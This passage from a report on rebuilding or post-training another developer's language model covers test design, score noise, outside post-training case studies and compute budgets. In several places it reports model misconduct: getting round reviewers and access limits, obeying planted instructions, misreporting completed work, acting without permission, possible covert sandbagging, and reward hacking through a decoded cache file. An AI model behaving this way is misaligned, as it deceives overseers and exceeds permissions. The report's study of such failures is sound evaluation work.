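| The original fault | Known failures, plus variations the training team has never seen | A rate above the agreed limit |

Refusals need two rows because a model could easily pass either one alone, by declining everything to avoid unsafe answers or by declining nothing to avoid refusing harmless questions. OpenAI plots the two measures against each other for this reason. In its tests of resistance to manipulation, half the attacking prompts came from a source that had supplied no training data. A custodian should do the same, since a model can learn to resist the attacks in its training set without resisting new ones.

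Several honesty tests are simple to build. OpenAI gives the model a question that needs a web search when the search tool is unavailable, and checks whether the final reply discloses that the tool was unavailable. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol omitted this disclosure ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In coding tasks designed to elicit false reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

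The same system card shows that two models from one developer can differ widely in how they behave in agent tasks. OpenAI ran all of these tests without the additional safeguards used in the product.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a refusal from an automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits decoy during a very hard security exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
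| Followed improper instructions found on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |

A model with a zero in such a table may still fail sometimes. If it fails none of n independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence, which is 1% for 300 trials. OpenAI warns that the absence of attacks on the decoy doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

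By the same arithmetic, if the fault that prompted the rebuild affects one answer in 10,000, a custodian would need about 30,000 ordinary requests for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. A better test is to collect situations that trigger the fault, confirm that the original model fails in them, and try the rebuilt model on those situations and on versions that are reworded, translated or set in longer conversations. This won't find a hidden password unless the testers have some idea what it is.

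### Noise, contamination and equal scores

A score from one test run is only an estimate. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so a score of two-thirds has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 3.0 points if the results are independent. The fall from 67.8% to 65.6% in Amazon's GLM-4.5-Air pipeline was 2.2 points, which is less than one standard error.

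Comparing the models task by task is more precise. The later model solved 11 fewer tasks. Suppose the earlier model solved 30 that the later one missed, and the later one solved 19 that the earlier one missed. The standard error of the difference is then √(30 + 19), or seven tasks, which is 1.4 percentage points. The gap is 1.6 standard errors, still short of the two that researchers usually want.

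Scores also vary when the same training is repeated. The Allen Institute mid-trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 twice from the same starting point. One run scored 66.8 in mathematics and 38.4 in coding, and the other scored 65.4 and 39.3. RL results can vary far more, as the lucky runs with random rewards on OLMo-2 showed. A custodian that can afford it should run the final stage at least twice. If it trains several versions and keeps the one with the best score, it needs a second set of tests for the final figure, because part of that version's lead over the others will be luck.

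Mistakes in the test can matter as much. OpenAI misconfigured its evaluation of GPT-6 Astra on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and corrected the scores 19 days after publishing them. An outsider with new software should first test the original assistant and check that the results match the published ones.

Contamination can skew a comparison between the original model and the rebuild. If the pretraining data contained test questions, both models are affected, because they start from the same pretrained weights. But their post-training data differs, so test questions in public SFT sets can give the rebuild an advantage over the original, and questions in the original's post-training data can do the opposite. Tests of behaviour can leak too. OpenAI has released a set of scenarios called Model Spec Evals, which anyone can now train on, deliberately or by accident.

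Even clean, equal scores can hide differences that users would notice. Two models that each solve 350 of 500 tasks could solve quite different ones. In the extreme case, they would share only 200 successes, and a user who switched models would get a different result on 300 tasks. Models can also reach the same score with answers of different lengths. On the professional version of HealthBench, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's raw score of 68.2, with answers averaging 3,185 characters, becomes 64.7. A model with the same raw score and answers averaging 5,000 characters would get 59.4.

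In a more worrying example from the character-training experiment, the researchers studied misalignment by creating a persona that gives subtly harmful advice while appearing helpful. Qwen 2.5 7B with this persona scored 73.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 74.1 for the original. That difference is well within the margin of error, so a custodian that relied on MMLU would not have noticed the change. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the score fell from 54.7 to 35.6.

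The benign personas had side effects too, although the researchers report little or no effect on general ability. Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell to 47.9 with a persona devoted to human flourishing and to 47.4 with the loving one, while its score on a test of common-sense language rose by more than ten points with both. Changing a model's manner can change scores that seem unrelated to it, so the character stage needs the full set of tests as well.

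### When the developer misses its own target

OpenAI, which has its own pipeline and private tests, met this problem in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had got worse in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

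OpenAI had just reported large gains in these areas. It had published the system card for GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks before it dropped the next version. The greater ability and the worse conduct may be connected. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), Jain explained that the model had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Training that rewards a model for finishing a task can also teach it to carry on when it lacks permission, unless the grading penalises that.

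A custodian that tested only for ability would have accepted GPT-6.1 Astra as an improvement. OpenAI caught the fault because it tested honesty and permission separately and was willing to hold back a release over the results. It could also abandon the model and work on later ones. In November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model. A custodian has no later model to turn to, so it has to plan for the possibility that the final run fails and a second attempt is needed.

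The case also weakens one argument for leaving retraining to the developer, because even with the original pipeline, a new training run may not preserve the behaviour of the last one. Owning the pipeline still gives the developer a better chance of noticing the change.

### Testing without the developer's private evaluations

An outsider can reconstruct many of the tests from published descriptions. The missing search tool, the refusal from an automatic reviewer and the workplace tasks are all clearly designed, so an engineering team could build its own versions. Model Spec Evals covers as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each, which makes it a useful first check. The method of setting values against each other works for any two models that will answer requests. If the custodian still has access to the original assistant, it can give thousands of new prompts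 to both the original and the new model, compare their answers, and have people read the pairs that differ most.

Records of real use are harder to replace. OpenAI draws its most difficult safety tests from actual conversations, and its tests of factual accuracy from conversations that users flagged as wrong. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, it simulated the model's behaviour on more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff. Astra was flagged for more serious misconduct about 53% less often than GPT-5.6 Sol on matched tasks. An outsider could run a similar simulation on its own staff's work, but it would see a narrower range of requests. It would also have to decide for itself what results are acceptable, because OpenAI's figures come from deliberately hard cases and aren't estimates of error rates in ordinary use.

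Private evaluations can still mislead, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always reasoned about how it would be graded in the decoy exercise, which makes its good behaviour there hard to interpret. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, quotes OpenAI's admission that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." An outsider would have the same difficulty and fewer tools. It could reduce the problem by first releasing the rebuilt model to a small group of users who have agreed to monitoring, for tasks where they can reverse mistakes. It could also keep the original available until both models have handled the same work for some time.

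## Outsiders who have post-trained another developer's model

Several organisations have post-trained another company's weights, and their results are the most direct evidence of what a custodian could do. All of them used weights that the original developer had chosen to publish. Some started from base weights and others from a finished assistant. Most tried to match only some of the original's abilities.

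### Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1

Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 as base weights and as post-trained "instruct" models. Four months later, the Allen Institute for AI published Tülu 3, its own post-trained versions of the 8- and 70-billion-parameter base models. Because both teams started from the same weights, any difference between Tülu 3 and Meta's instruct models of the same size comes from post-training.

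The institute used SFT on about 940,000 examples, DPO on about 270,000 preference pairs and RLVR on about 30,000 prompts. Nathan Lambert roughly estimates that this cost over $1 million, and that Meta's post-training of the whole Llama 3.1 family cost over $50 million.

The institute reported that Tülu 3 beat Meta's instruct models on the average of 12 tests, by 76.0 to 73.4 at 70 billion parameters and by 64.8 to 62.2 at 8 billion. Three tests account for nearly all of the smaller model's lead:

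| Test | Tülu 3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 85.5 | 75.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat quality) | 34.5 | 24.2 |
| PopQA (facts about obscure subjects) | 29.1 | 20.2 |
| Average of the other nine | 69.8 | 69.6 |

Meta's 8B model was better than Tülu 3 at general knowledge and coding, and its 70B model was better at following precise instructions, scoring 88.0 on IFEval to Tülu 3's 83.2. The institute had used these tests while developing its recipe, which probably helped Tülu 3's scores. The results suggest that a small team using published methods roughly matched Meta on short tasks in English. The team left long documents, tool use and other languages for later work.

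The comparison soon went out of date. In December 2024, Meta released Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model. Meta reported an IFEval score of 92.1 and attributed the model's gains to better post-training. Reasoning models then changed what post-training could achieve. Tülu 3 70B scored 63.0 on MATH. A year later, the smaller Olmo 3 scored 95.6 after SFT alone, although it was allowed to write out far more reasoning.

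### Composer 2 and 2.5

The largest known case is Composer 2, a coding model that Cursor released in March 2026. It is built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor did not mention Kimi at the launch, but according to VentureBeat, within hours a developer found the name in the model ID that Cursor's software was sending over the network.

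#### What Cursor started from

To choose a model to post-train, Cursor compared three open models on knowledge of software libraries, working out a file's contents after many edits, and predicting Cursor's private code. K2.5 answered 83.2% of the library questions, against 79.2% for GLM-5 and 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. DeepSeek did best on the other two tests. Cursor chose K2.5 for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. It ignored scores on agent tasks because RL can change those abilities so much that the starting scores predict little.

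The K2.5 weights had already been post-trained, although Cursor's Rush calls K2.5 an "open base model" in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Moonshot's paper, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), says that the company released the post-trained checkpoint, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face lists no separate base version. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that both Composer models use the same open-source checkpoint, which is evidence against Cursor having received earlier weights privately.

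Cursor therefore retrained a finished assistant, which makes Composer weaker evidence about post-training from base weights. K2.5 could already use tools, reason at length and fix software bugs. Cursor's training may have overwritten some of these abilities, but the company has not published a run from base weights. Moonshot did release a base version of the earlier Kimi K2, which would have allowed a cleaner test but was not trained on the roughly 15 trillion additional tokens of text and images that went into K2.5.

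#### Training on code

Cursor first continued K2.5's pretraining on a large dataset, mostly code. It trained mainly on passages of 32,000 tokens, then more briefly on passages of 256,000 tokens, and then did a little SFT on coding tasks. This is closer to mid-training than to post-training, so Cursor changed what the model knew as well as how it behaved.

In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Composer 2's research lead, Federico Cassano, says that training on code teaches the model about libraries and common patterns, but the model learns to predict the bad code in the data as well as the good. He says RL then teaches it to write correct code consistently and to use Cursor's tools.

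#### Practising in a copy of the product

During RL, the model worked in simulated Cursor sessions with the same tools that customers' models use. Cursor ran a second copy of its servers because some tools, such as the one that searches a codebase by meaning, depend on them. Each attempt ran in its own virtual machine, and the system could start more than 500 virtual machines per second in each cluster.

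Cassano says this realism matters because the model can sometimes tell it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks that would earn a better reward there. A custodian who trains the model in a rough imitation of the original product could therefore teach it habits that don't carry over to real use.

Cursor bought no environments from vendors. Cassano points out that GitHub holds a huge number of software projects, and that a model can install what each one needs to run. Cursor's product page *Composer* says that earlier Composer models did some of this set-up and checked the results. The approach suits coding much better than office work.

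On long tasks, the text of a session can exceed what the model can read at once, so Cursor trained the model to summarise its work and continue from the summary. Every summary receives the session's final reward, so training makes useful summaries more likely and ones that lose important details less likely.

Cursor had to choose many RL settings that developers disagree on, and its report explains several of those choices. The report does not fully explain how the system judges correctness, and Cassano declined to answer when the interviewer asked him about the reward signal.

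#### Rewards for behaviour

A model that solves tasks can still be unpleasant to work with, so Cursor added smaller rewards for coding style and communication. It also penalised bad habits, such as writing a to-do list and leaving items unfinished. During training, the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at times it stopped using any tool except the command line. Cursor watched for such changes and occasionally added rewards to correct them.

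Another penalty discouraged unnecessary work:

C(x) = [ (1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1 ] / [ k(1 − q) ]

Here x combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns in an attempt, while k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, for example, the first unit of work adds 0.83 to the penalty, but going from 99 units to 100 adds only 0.10. The penalty therefore strongly encourages the model to answer easy questions quickly but does little to make it cut long jobs short.

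For Composer 2.5, Cursor added a more precise way of correcting behaviour. Suppose the model makes hundreds of tool calls and one of them names a tool that doesn't exist. The mistake hardly affects the final reward, so ordinary RL barely discourages it. Cursor inserted a hint listing the available tools at that point in the transcript and recorded how it changed the model's probabilities. It then trained the model to give similar probabilities without the hint. This is a form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is the same model with the hint in its context.

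A custodian could use this method to correct a known fault if it can find where the fault occurs in a transcript and write a hint that prevents it. Cursor says it used the method for various coding and communication habits, but does not report how well it worked for each.

Cursor also trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model being trained has to rebuild it so that the original tests pass. This led to some elaborate reward hacking. In one case, the model found a type checker's leftover cache file and decoded it to recover the deleted function's signature. Cursor used monitoring agents to catch such cases.

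Finally, Cursor trains the model on signs that customers were happy or unhappy with what it did. Cassano says this can yield a new version every few hours, but only once the model is good enough that people want to use it. An outsider without customers would have to skip this stage.

#### Computing and staff effort

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of the computing used to build Composer 2 went into the Kimi base model and the rest into Cursor's own training. For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85%. If both statements count computing the same way, Cursor used about three times as much as Kimi's developers for the first model and 5.7 times as much for the second.

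Only Cursor has reported these shares. Moonshot's statement, which Willison reproduced, mentions "high-compute RL training" but gives no amount. Cursor's share also includes the continued pretraining, and the company has not said how much went to RL. A high share of the computing does not mean that Cursor's training accounts for the same share of the model's ability. Each extra unit of training usually adds less than the one before, and Cursor could not have started without the abilities K2.5 already had.

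Cassano says Cursor has tens of thousands of GPUs. It had trouble finding one cluster large enough for the whole job, so it updated the weights in one place and generated attempts elsewhere, using four clusters far apart. When few customers were using the previous Composer model, Cursor also used the processors that ran it. The full model takes up about a terabyte, but each training step changes it so little that the update compresses to a few gigabytes.

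This arrangement would let a custodian rent smaller clusters, which are easier to find. But it would also put copies of the secret weights in several places, and Cursor's generating clusters were part of a service run by another company, Fireworks AI.

Cassano also argues that generating attempts need not take more computing than training on them. For each token, an update needs about three times as much arithmetic as generation, so a perfectly efficient generator would need only a third as many processors as the trainer. For Olmo 3, the Allen Institute used two and a half times as many processors for generation as for training, and Cassano blames ratios like that on slow open-source software. His figure is a theoretical limit, and he does not give the ratio Cursor achieved, but it suggests that better generation software could save an outsider a good deal of money.

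#### CursorBench and the public tests

Cursor built its own test, CursorBench, from its engineering team's real sessions. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, but the request is only 390 characters long. In one task, the request is a short complaint that a program reports failure after its second and third attempts have succeeded. The model has to search the code and server logs full of unrelated warnings to find the cause, a bug in a build tool.

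The tasks come from private code, so they are unlikely to be in other companies' training data. But Cursor wrote the test and trained Composer in the same software that runs the test, so the public scores are a useful check.

| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| Kimi K2.5, tested by Moonshot | – | 50.8 | 73.0 |
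| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4, tested by Cursor | 63.9 | 66.5 | 76.8 |

SWE-bench Multilingual tests how well a model fixes bugs in several programming languages. Composer 2 beat K2.5 on it by 8.6 points when Cursor ran both models, but by only 0.7 points using Moonshot's own figure for K2.5. Moonshot had not trained K2.5 in Cursor's harness, which may be why it scored lower there. The gain on Terminal-Bench is more convincing because it is at least 10.9 points with either figure.

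Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 on Terminal-Bench and 79.8 on SWE-bench Multilingual. On a harder version of CursorBench, it scored 63.2, up from 52.2 for Composer 2. In Cursor's comparison, it scored close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on all three benchmarks, but well below GPT-5.5's 82.7 on Terminal-Bench.

An independent comparison largely supports this. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Composer 2.5 at 63 on its index of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67 and GPT-5.5 scored 65, each in its own developer's software and at a high effort setting. Composer cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, versus $4.14 for Claude. By mid-2026, an outsider had brought another company's model close to the performance of the best publicly available coding agents.

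#### Moonshot's own next model

Comparing Composer with K2.5 favors Cursor, because Moonshot was also improving its model. SemiAnalysis dates K2.5 to 27 January 2026 and its successor, Kimi K2.6, to 20 April, about a month after Composer 2. The K2.6 scores below come from Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* page.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
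| Kimi K2.6 | 66.7 | 76.7 |
| Composer 2.5 | 69.3 | 79.8 |

Moonshot's general model, K2.6, beat Composer 2 on both coding tests, and Composer 2.5 then beat K2.6. Composer 2.5 led by only 2.6 points on Terminal-Bench 2.0, or about two of its 89 tasks, and by 3.1 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, or about nine of its 300 tasks. The companies also used different harnesses, and K2.6 might score lower in Cursor's, as K2.5 did.

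K2.6 also improved well beyond coding. Its score rose from 27.8 to 50.0 on Toolathlon, a test of using many kinds of software tools, and from 74.9 to 83.2 on BrowseComp, a test of finding hard-to-locate facts online. Cursor has published no comparable results for Composer. Moonshot has not said how much computing K2.6 took, so it is also impossible to tell which company used its computing better. NVIDIA lists even the size of K2.6's training data as undisclosed.

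#### What Cursor left out

Cassano says that Cursor cares only about software engineering inside its own product. He compares a model's weights to a storage drive with limited space, all of which Cursor wanted to use for that one job. Composer 2.5 takes only text as input, although K2.5 can also take images and video. Cursor's published tests do not cover medical questions, creative writing or refusals of dangerous requests, so they don't show whether Composer 2.5 kept K2.5's abilities in those areas.

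Cursor is also moving away from other companies' weights. Cassano says Cursor started with K2.5 because a model built from scratch would have taken much longer to reach users. With Composer 2.5, Cursor announced that it was training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. In *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, Moon (2026) describes it as the first model SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, according to Cursor (2026).

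### General assistants from base weights

Two projects from 2025 are closer to a custodian's task, because they started from true base weights and tried to make general assistants.

Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, the 106-billion-parameter base model that Amazon later used. The company trained it first on worked answers from other models, including DeepSeek-R1, and then with RL on mathematics, coding, science, logic, web research and software engineering. The work used 512 H200 processors for about two months. If all of them ran throughout, that is roughly 740,000 GPU-hours, over five times the upper figure for Olmo 3.1 Think.

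Prime Intellect reported that INTELLECT-3 beat Z.ai's finished version of the same model. As with Composer, the margin depends on who tested the original:

| Test | INTELLECT-3 | GLM-4.5-Air, tested by Prime Intellect | GLM-4.5-Air, tested by Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 90.8 | 84.6 | 89.4 |
| GPQA | 74.4 | 73.3 | 75.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | 81.9 | 73.9 | 81.4 |

The two models are about equal on Z.ai's own figures. That is still a good result for an outsider, but less impressive than the eight-point lead that Prime Intellect's test of general knowledge suggests. The headline results do not cover safety, everyday chat or long tasks with tools.

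Amazon's later work on the same base model was broader in scope. In separate tests, Amazon's model and INTELLECT-3 performed almost equally well in reasoning. Both scored 88.0 on the 2025 AIME, and Amazon's scored 73.5 on GPQA after its reasoning stage. The two teams used different recipes, so the similar results suggest that the base model and public reasoning data mattered more than the details of either recipe.

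Nous Research, a company that specialises in retraining open models, released Hermes 4 in August 2025. The largest version of Hermes 4 started from the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base. Nous trained it on about five million examples, many of them long solutions that had passed an automatic check. Nous used graders to select examples but did not run RL on the model. The final training took about 72,000 B200 processor-hours, or a little over two weeks on the 192 processors Nous used.

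Hermes 4 scored about 78% on the 2025 AIME, far higher than anyone expected of Meta's 2024 assistant, which did not write long reasoning before answering. Much of this gain comes from a year of progress in reasoning data that Meta did not have when it trained its version.

Nous also chose to change how the model behaved. On a test Nous built from requests that assistants often refuse, Hermes 4 answered 57%, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 each answered under 20%. Nous counted a refusal as correct for a few kinds of request, such as those involving self-harm or the exploitation of children. Hermes 4 shows that an outsider with base weights can easily adopt a different policy on refusals, but Nous did not try to reproduce Meta's.

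### Two small replications

Hugging Face began Open-R1 in January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1 without its training data or code. Hugging Face planned to reproduce first the small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, then the RL that produced R1-Zero, and finally the full training process from base weights to a reasoning model.

By May 2025, Hugging Face had completed the first goal. It trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 350,000 checked solutions written by R1. The model scored 52.7 on the 2024 AIME and 89.0 on MATH-500, while DeepSeek's equivalent scored 51.3 and 93.5. The team had shown that outsiders could copy R1's reasoning into a small model while R1 was available to write the solutions, but it had not reproduced the large-scale RL that gave R1 those abilities. The project's early progress shows that copying a reasoning model is much easier than repeating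 its training, though other groups have since run similar RL.

Pluralis, an AI research company, tested how little equipment a full pipeline needs. In *From Base to Reasoning Model*, researcher Shamane Siri describes taking the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model through mid-training, SFT, preference tuning and RL within weeks. The introduction mentions the 3-billion-parameter version, but the experiment didn't use it. All the work ran on one machine with eight A100 processors, using data and settings adapted from Hugging Face's SmolLM3.

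| After | GSM8K | GSM-Plus (harder variants) | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base training | 2% | 3% | 23% |
| Mid-training | 34% | 26% | 26% |
| SFT | 37% | 28% | 27% |
| Preference tuning | 37% | 27% | 21% |
| RL | 72% | 60% | 27% |

RL nearly doubled the score in school mathematics. In science, it only brought the score back to its level after SFT, probably because every RL task was a mathematics problem. The final model scored 57% on IFEval, while Siri measured 47% for Meta's own assistant of the same size. Most of the gain in following instructions came from SFT and preference tuning.

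The small machine also limited the length of the training examples. Preference tuning has to hold two copies of the model in memory, so Siri cut the length limit from about 24,000 tokens to 8,192 and dropped the longer examples. Siri thinks this is why that stage helped the model follow precise instructions but hurt its reasoning. An outsider whose machine has too little memory may therefore be unable to follow a published recipe, even with unlimited time.

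The computing was not trivial, even for such a small model. Mid-training covered 140 billion tokens, counting repeats, which would take at least 12 days at 40% of the machine's rated speed. Siri says that RL took longer than the other three stages combined. The model had only 1 billion parameters, and Siri did not test its coding, safety or behaviour in long conversations.

### One domain or all of them

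Outsiders have repeatedly matched or beaten the original developer in areas where a program can check the answer. Composer did so in coding and INTELLECT-3 in mathematics. Good graders are easy to build in these areas, and public tasks are plentiful. There is less evidence that outsiders can do this for writing and advice, where the developer's preference data matters more.

Amazon has come closest to matching the original developer's version of a model overall, and it started from true base weights. But its tests leave out much of what people use an assistant for, and no outsider has shown that it matched a leading developer's current model in every area. Composer 2.5 comes close to such models only in coding, and it was built on a model that Moonshot had already post-trained.

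All these outsiders also worked later than the original developers, with newer methods and often with answers from stronger models, so it is less impressive that they beat the developers' versions. Meta improved on its own 70B model within weeks of Tülu 3, and K2.6 passed Composer 2 in about a month. But a custodian would benefit from the same delay, because it has to restore an ability that already exists and does not need to keep up with the developer's next release.

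None of the teams tried to preserve the original model's behaviour. Cursor wanted a model that was better at programming and Nous wanted fewer refusals, while the others mainly wanted higher scores. Their work therefore provides little evidence about the fourth level of success, in which users get back the assistant they know with one fault corrected. GLM-4.5-Air would be a good model for testing that directly, since its base and finished weights are both public. A team could rebuild the assistant from the base, try to reproduce Z.ai's answers as closely as possible, and measure how often the two models' answers still differ on requests that neither team used in training.

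## A worked budget

Most of these outsiders published their scores but not their full costs, so a custodian would have to estimate its own budget item by item. The three budgets below range from following an open recipe to matching a current frontier model in every area. All three use a price of $2.74 an hour for an H100 processor and $500,000 a year for each staff member, including overheads. Leading laboratories pay their senior researchers far more than that.

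### From computation to dollars

Denain and Wu convert a training run's arithmetic into money with this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a processor could do each second if it were never idle. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers, it is 9.89 × 10¹⁴, which multiplied by 3,600 seconds gives 3.56 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves.

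A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to produce the prediction and four to work out how to change the weights. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count.

The SFT stage of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think provides a test. It used 22.1 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 32 billion × 22.1 billion, or 4.2 × 10²¹ operations. At 30% utilisation, that would take about 4,000 GPU-hours. Morrison and colleagues measured about 9,000 for each of the two final runs, which implies a utilisation of 13%, just below the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining and SFT. The true utilisation is a little higher, because the rule omits some of the attention computation for long texts.

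RL is harder to price because the processors spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Denain and Wu put utilization at 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. Olmo 3 Think falls near the bottom of the lower range. Training processed 18.7 billion tokens, and generating each token took another two operations per parameter. That totals 4.8 × 10²¹ operations over 95,900 GPU-hours, or 1.4% utilization. Counting discarded attempts would raise the figure somewhat, but an outsider using open software should not plan on 20%.

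### The price of a processor

The $2 an hour that the Allen Institute assumed in 2025 is now too low. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts completed H100 rentals from specialist cloud companies at $2.74 in mid-October, and the median advertised rate at $3.53. The large clouds charge more. IntuitionLabs, which compares price lists, found that Amazon charged $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time and $6.88 on demand. Runpod, a smaller provider, had raised its price from $3.29 to $3.99 since August.

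Sometimes GPUs can't be rented at short notice. According to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, on-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026, while typical contract prices rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* attributes the rush to demand for Claude and open models, and to newly funded AI companies looking for GPUs. The market may have loosened since. In December, brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* described start-ups that seemed to have rented too much. A custodian can't choose when a model fails, so it should budget for a month when GPUs are scarce and expensive.

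### Case A: a 32-billion-parameter model from an open recipe

Ettinger and colleagues report that post-training the first Olmo 3 Think took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s:

1,024 × 9 × 24 = 221,184 GPU-hours

That comes to $442,000 at $2 an hour, or $606,000 at $2.74. The processors were not all busy the whole time. A full set of DPO trials took only about 18 hours, with 64 processors per job, but the work stretched over several days because the cluster was unstable. A custodian renting a cluster would pay for gaps like these, so the nine days are a better guide to the cost than the hours of the successful runs. Continuing the RL for another 21 days, as the institute did for Olmo 3.1 Think, would add $309,000 at $2.74.

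The work took only nine days because the institute already had its recipe. For an outsider who had to rediscover the recipe, the best guide to the cost is the 1.78 million GPU-hours spent on post-training the whole Olmo 3 family, including experiments and failed runs. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that is $4.9 million. This total covers two model sizes and two versions of each, so it overstates the cost of one model. Multiplying the nine-day figure by the development multiple of 13 would overstate it further, because the nine days already include some trials.

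| Item | Following the recipe | Rediscovering it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing at $2.74 an hour | $0.6 million | $4.9 million |
| Staff (assumed) | 6 people for 4 months, $1.0 million | 15 people for 10 months, $6.3 million |
| **Total** | **$1.6 million** | **$11.1 million** |

In both versions, labor costs more than computing. Even at Amazon's prepaid price of $5.97, following the recipe would cost only $2.3 million. The total depends far more on whether the published recipe works on the custodian's base weights than on the price of computing.

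Two further costs could raise the second total. One is generating new training answers instead of downloading the institute's. The institute's own data generation took the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100-hours, or $4.4 million, judging by energy use, which is only a rough proxy for speed.

The other is the size of the model used for experiments. The institute developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it quickly to the large one. A custodian with only the 32-billion-parameter weights would have no smaller model from the same family to experiment on. Running the same 1.64 million hours of experiments on the large model would take about 4.6 times as long and cost roughly $21 million. Some trials can use an unrelated small model, but differences between base models make the results less reliable.

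### Case B: a trillion-parameter coding specialist

Cursor has not published the amount of computing behind Composer 2.5, so any estimate has to start from Kimi K2.5, the model it was built on. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then trained K2.5 on roughly 15 trillion more, which makes about 30.5 trillion. With 32 billion active parameters, the base took

6 × 32 billion × 30.5 trillion = 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations

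If Cursor's own training was 85% of the total compute and the base model's was 15%, Cursor's part was 5.67 times as large (85/15), or 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Utilisation | GPU-hours | At $2 an hour | At $2.74 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 47 million | $93 million | $128 million |
| 5% | 186 million | $373 million | $511 million |

Assuming forty people work on it for a year, staff would add $20 million, bringing the total to $148 million or $531 million. If utilisation were 1.4%, as in Olmo 3's RL, the computing alone would cost $1.8 billion. Utilisation therefore affects this budget more than anything else, so a custodian would have good reason to spend several months improving its software before starting the main run.

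The higher utilisation fits better with what Cursor has said about its resources. Composer 2.5 came out about two months after Composer 2. To do all the work in 60 days, Cursor would have needed about 32,000 H100s at 20% utilisation, or 129,000 at 5%. Its research lead spoke of tens of thousands. The comparison is loose, since newer processors are faster and some of the training may have started before Composer 2 came out. Part of Cursor's share was also continued pretraining, which uses processors more efficiently than RL.

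It is unclear whether the 85% is a share of operations or of money. If it is a share of money, the base model would have cost $13–30 million at 15–35% utilisation and $2.74 an hour, and Cursor's part would have cost $73–170 million. Cursor may also have left out failed runs and experiments, in which case the true cost was higher under either reading.

Tasks would add little to the budget, because an automated pipeline can make coding tasks for under $200 each. But a custodian could not prepare them all in advance, and would need someone to keep supplying them throughout the run. Cursor found that the model came to solve most of its training problems during RL, so the company kept selecting and creating harder ones.

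A custodian might also decide that it needs less computing. Cursor's own training of the earlier Composer 2 used about three times as much computing as the base model's training. That amount would cost $68 million at 20% utilisation.

### Case C: a general match for a frontier model

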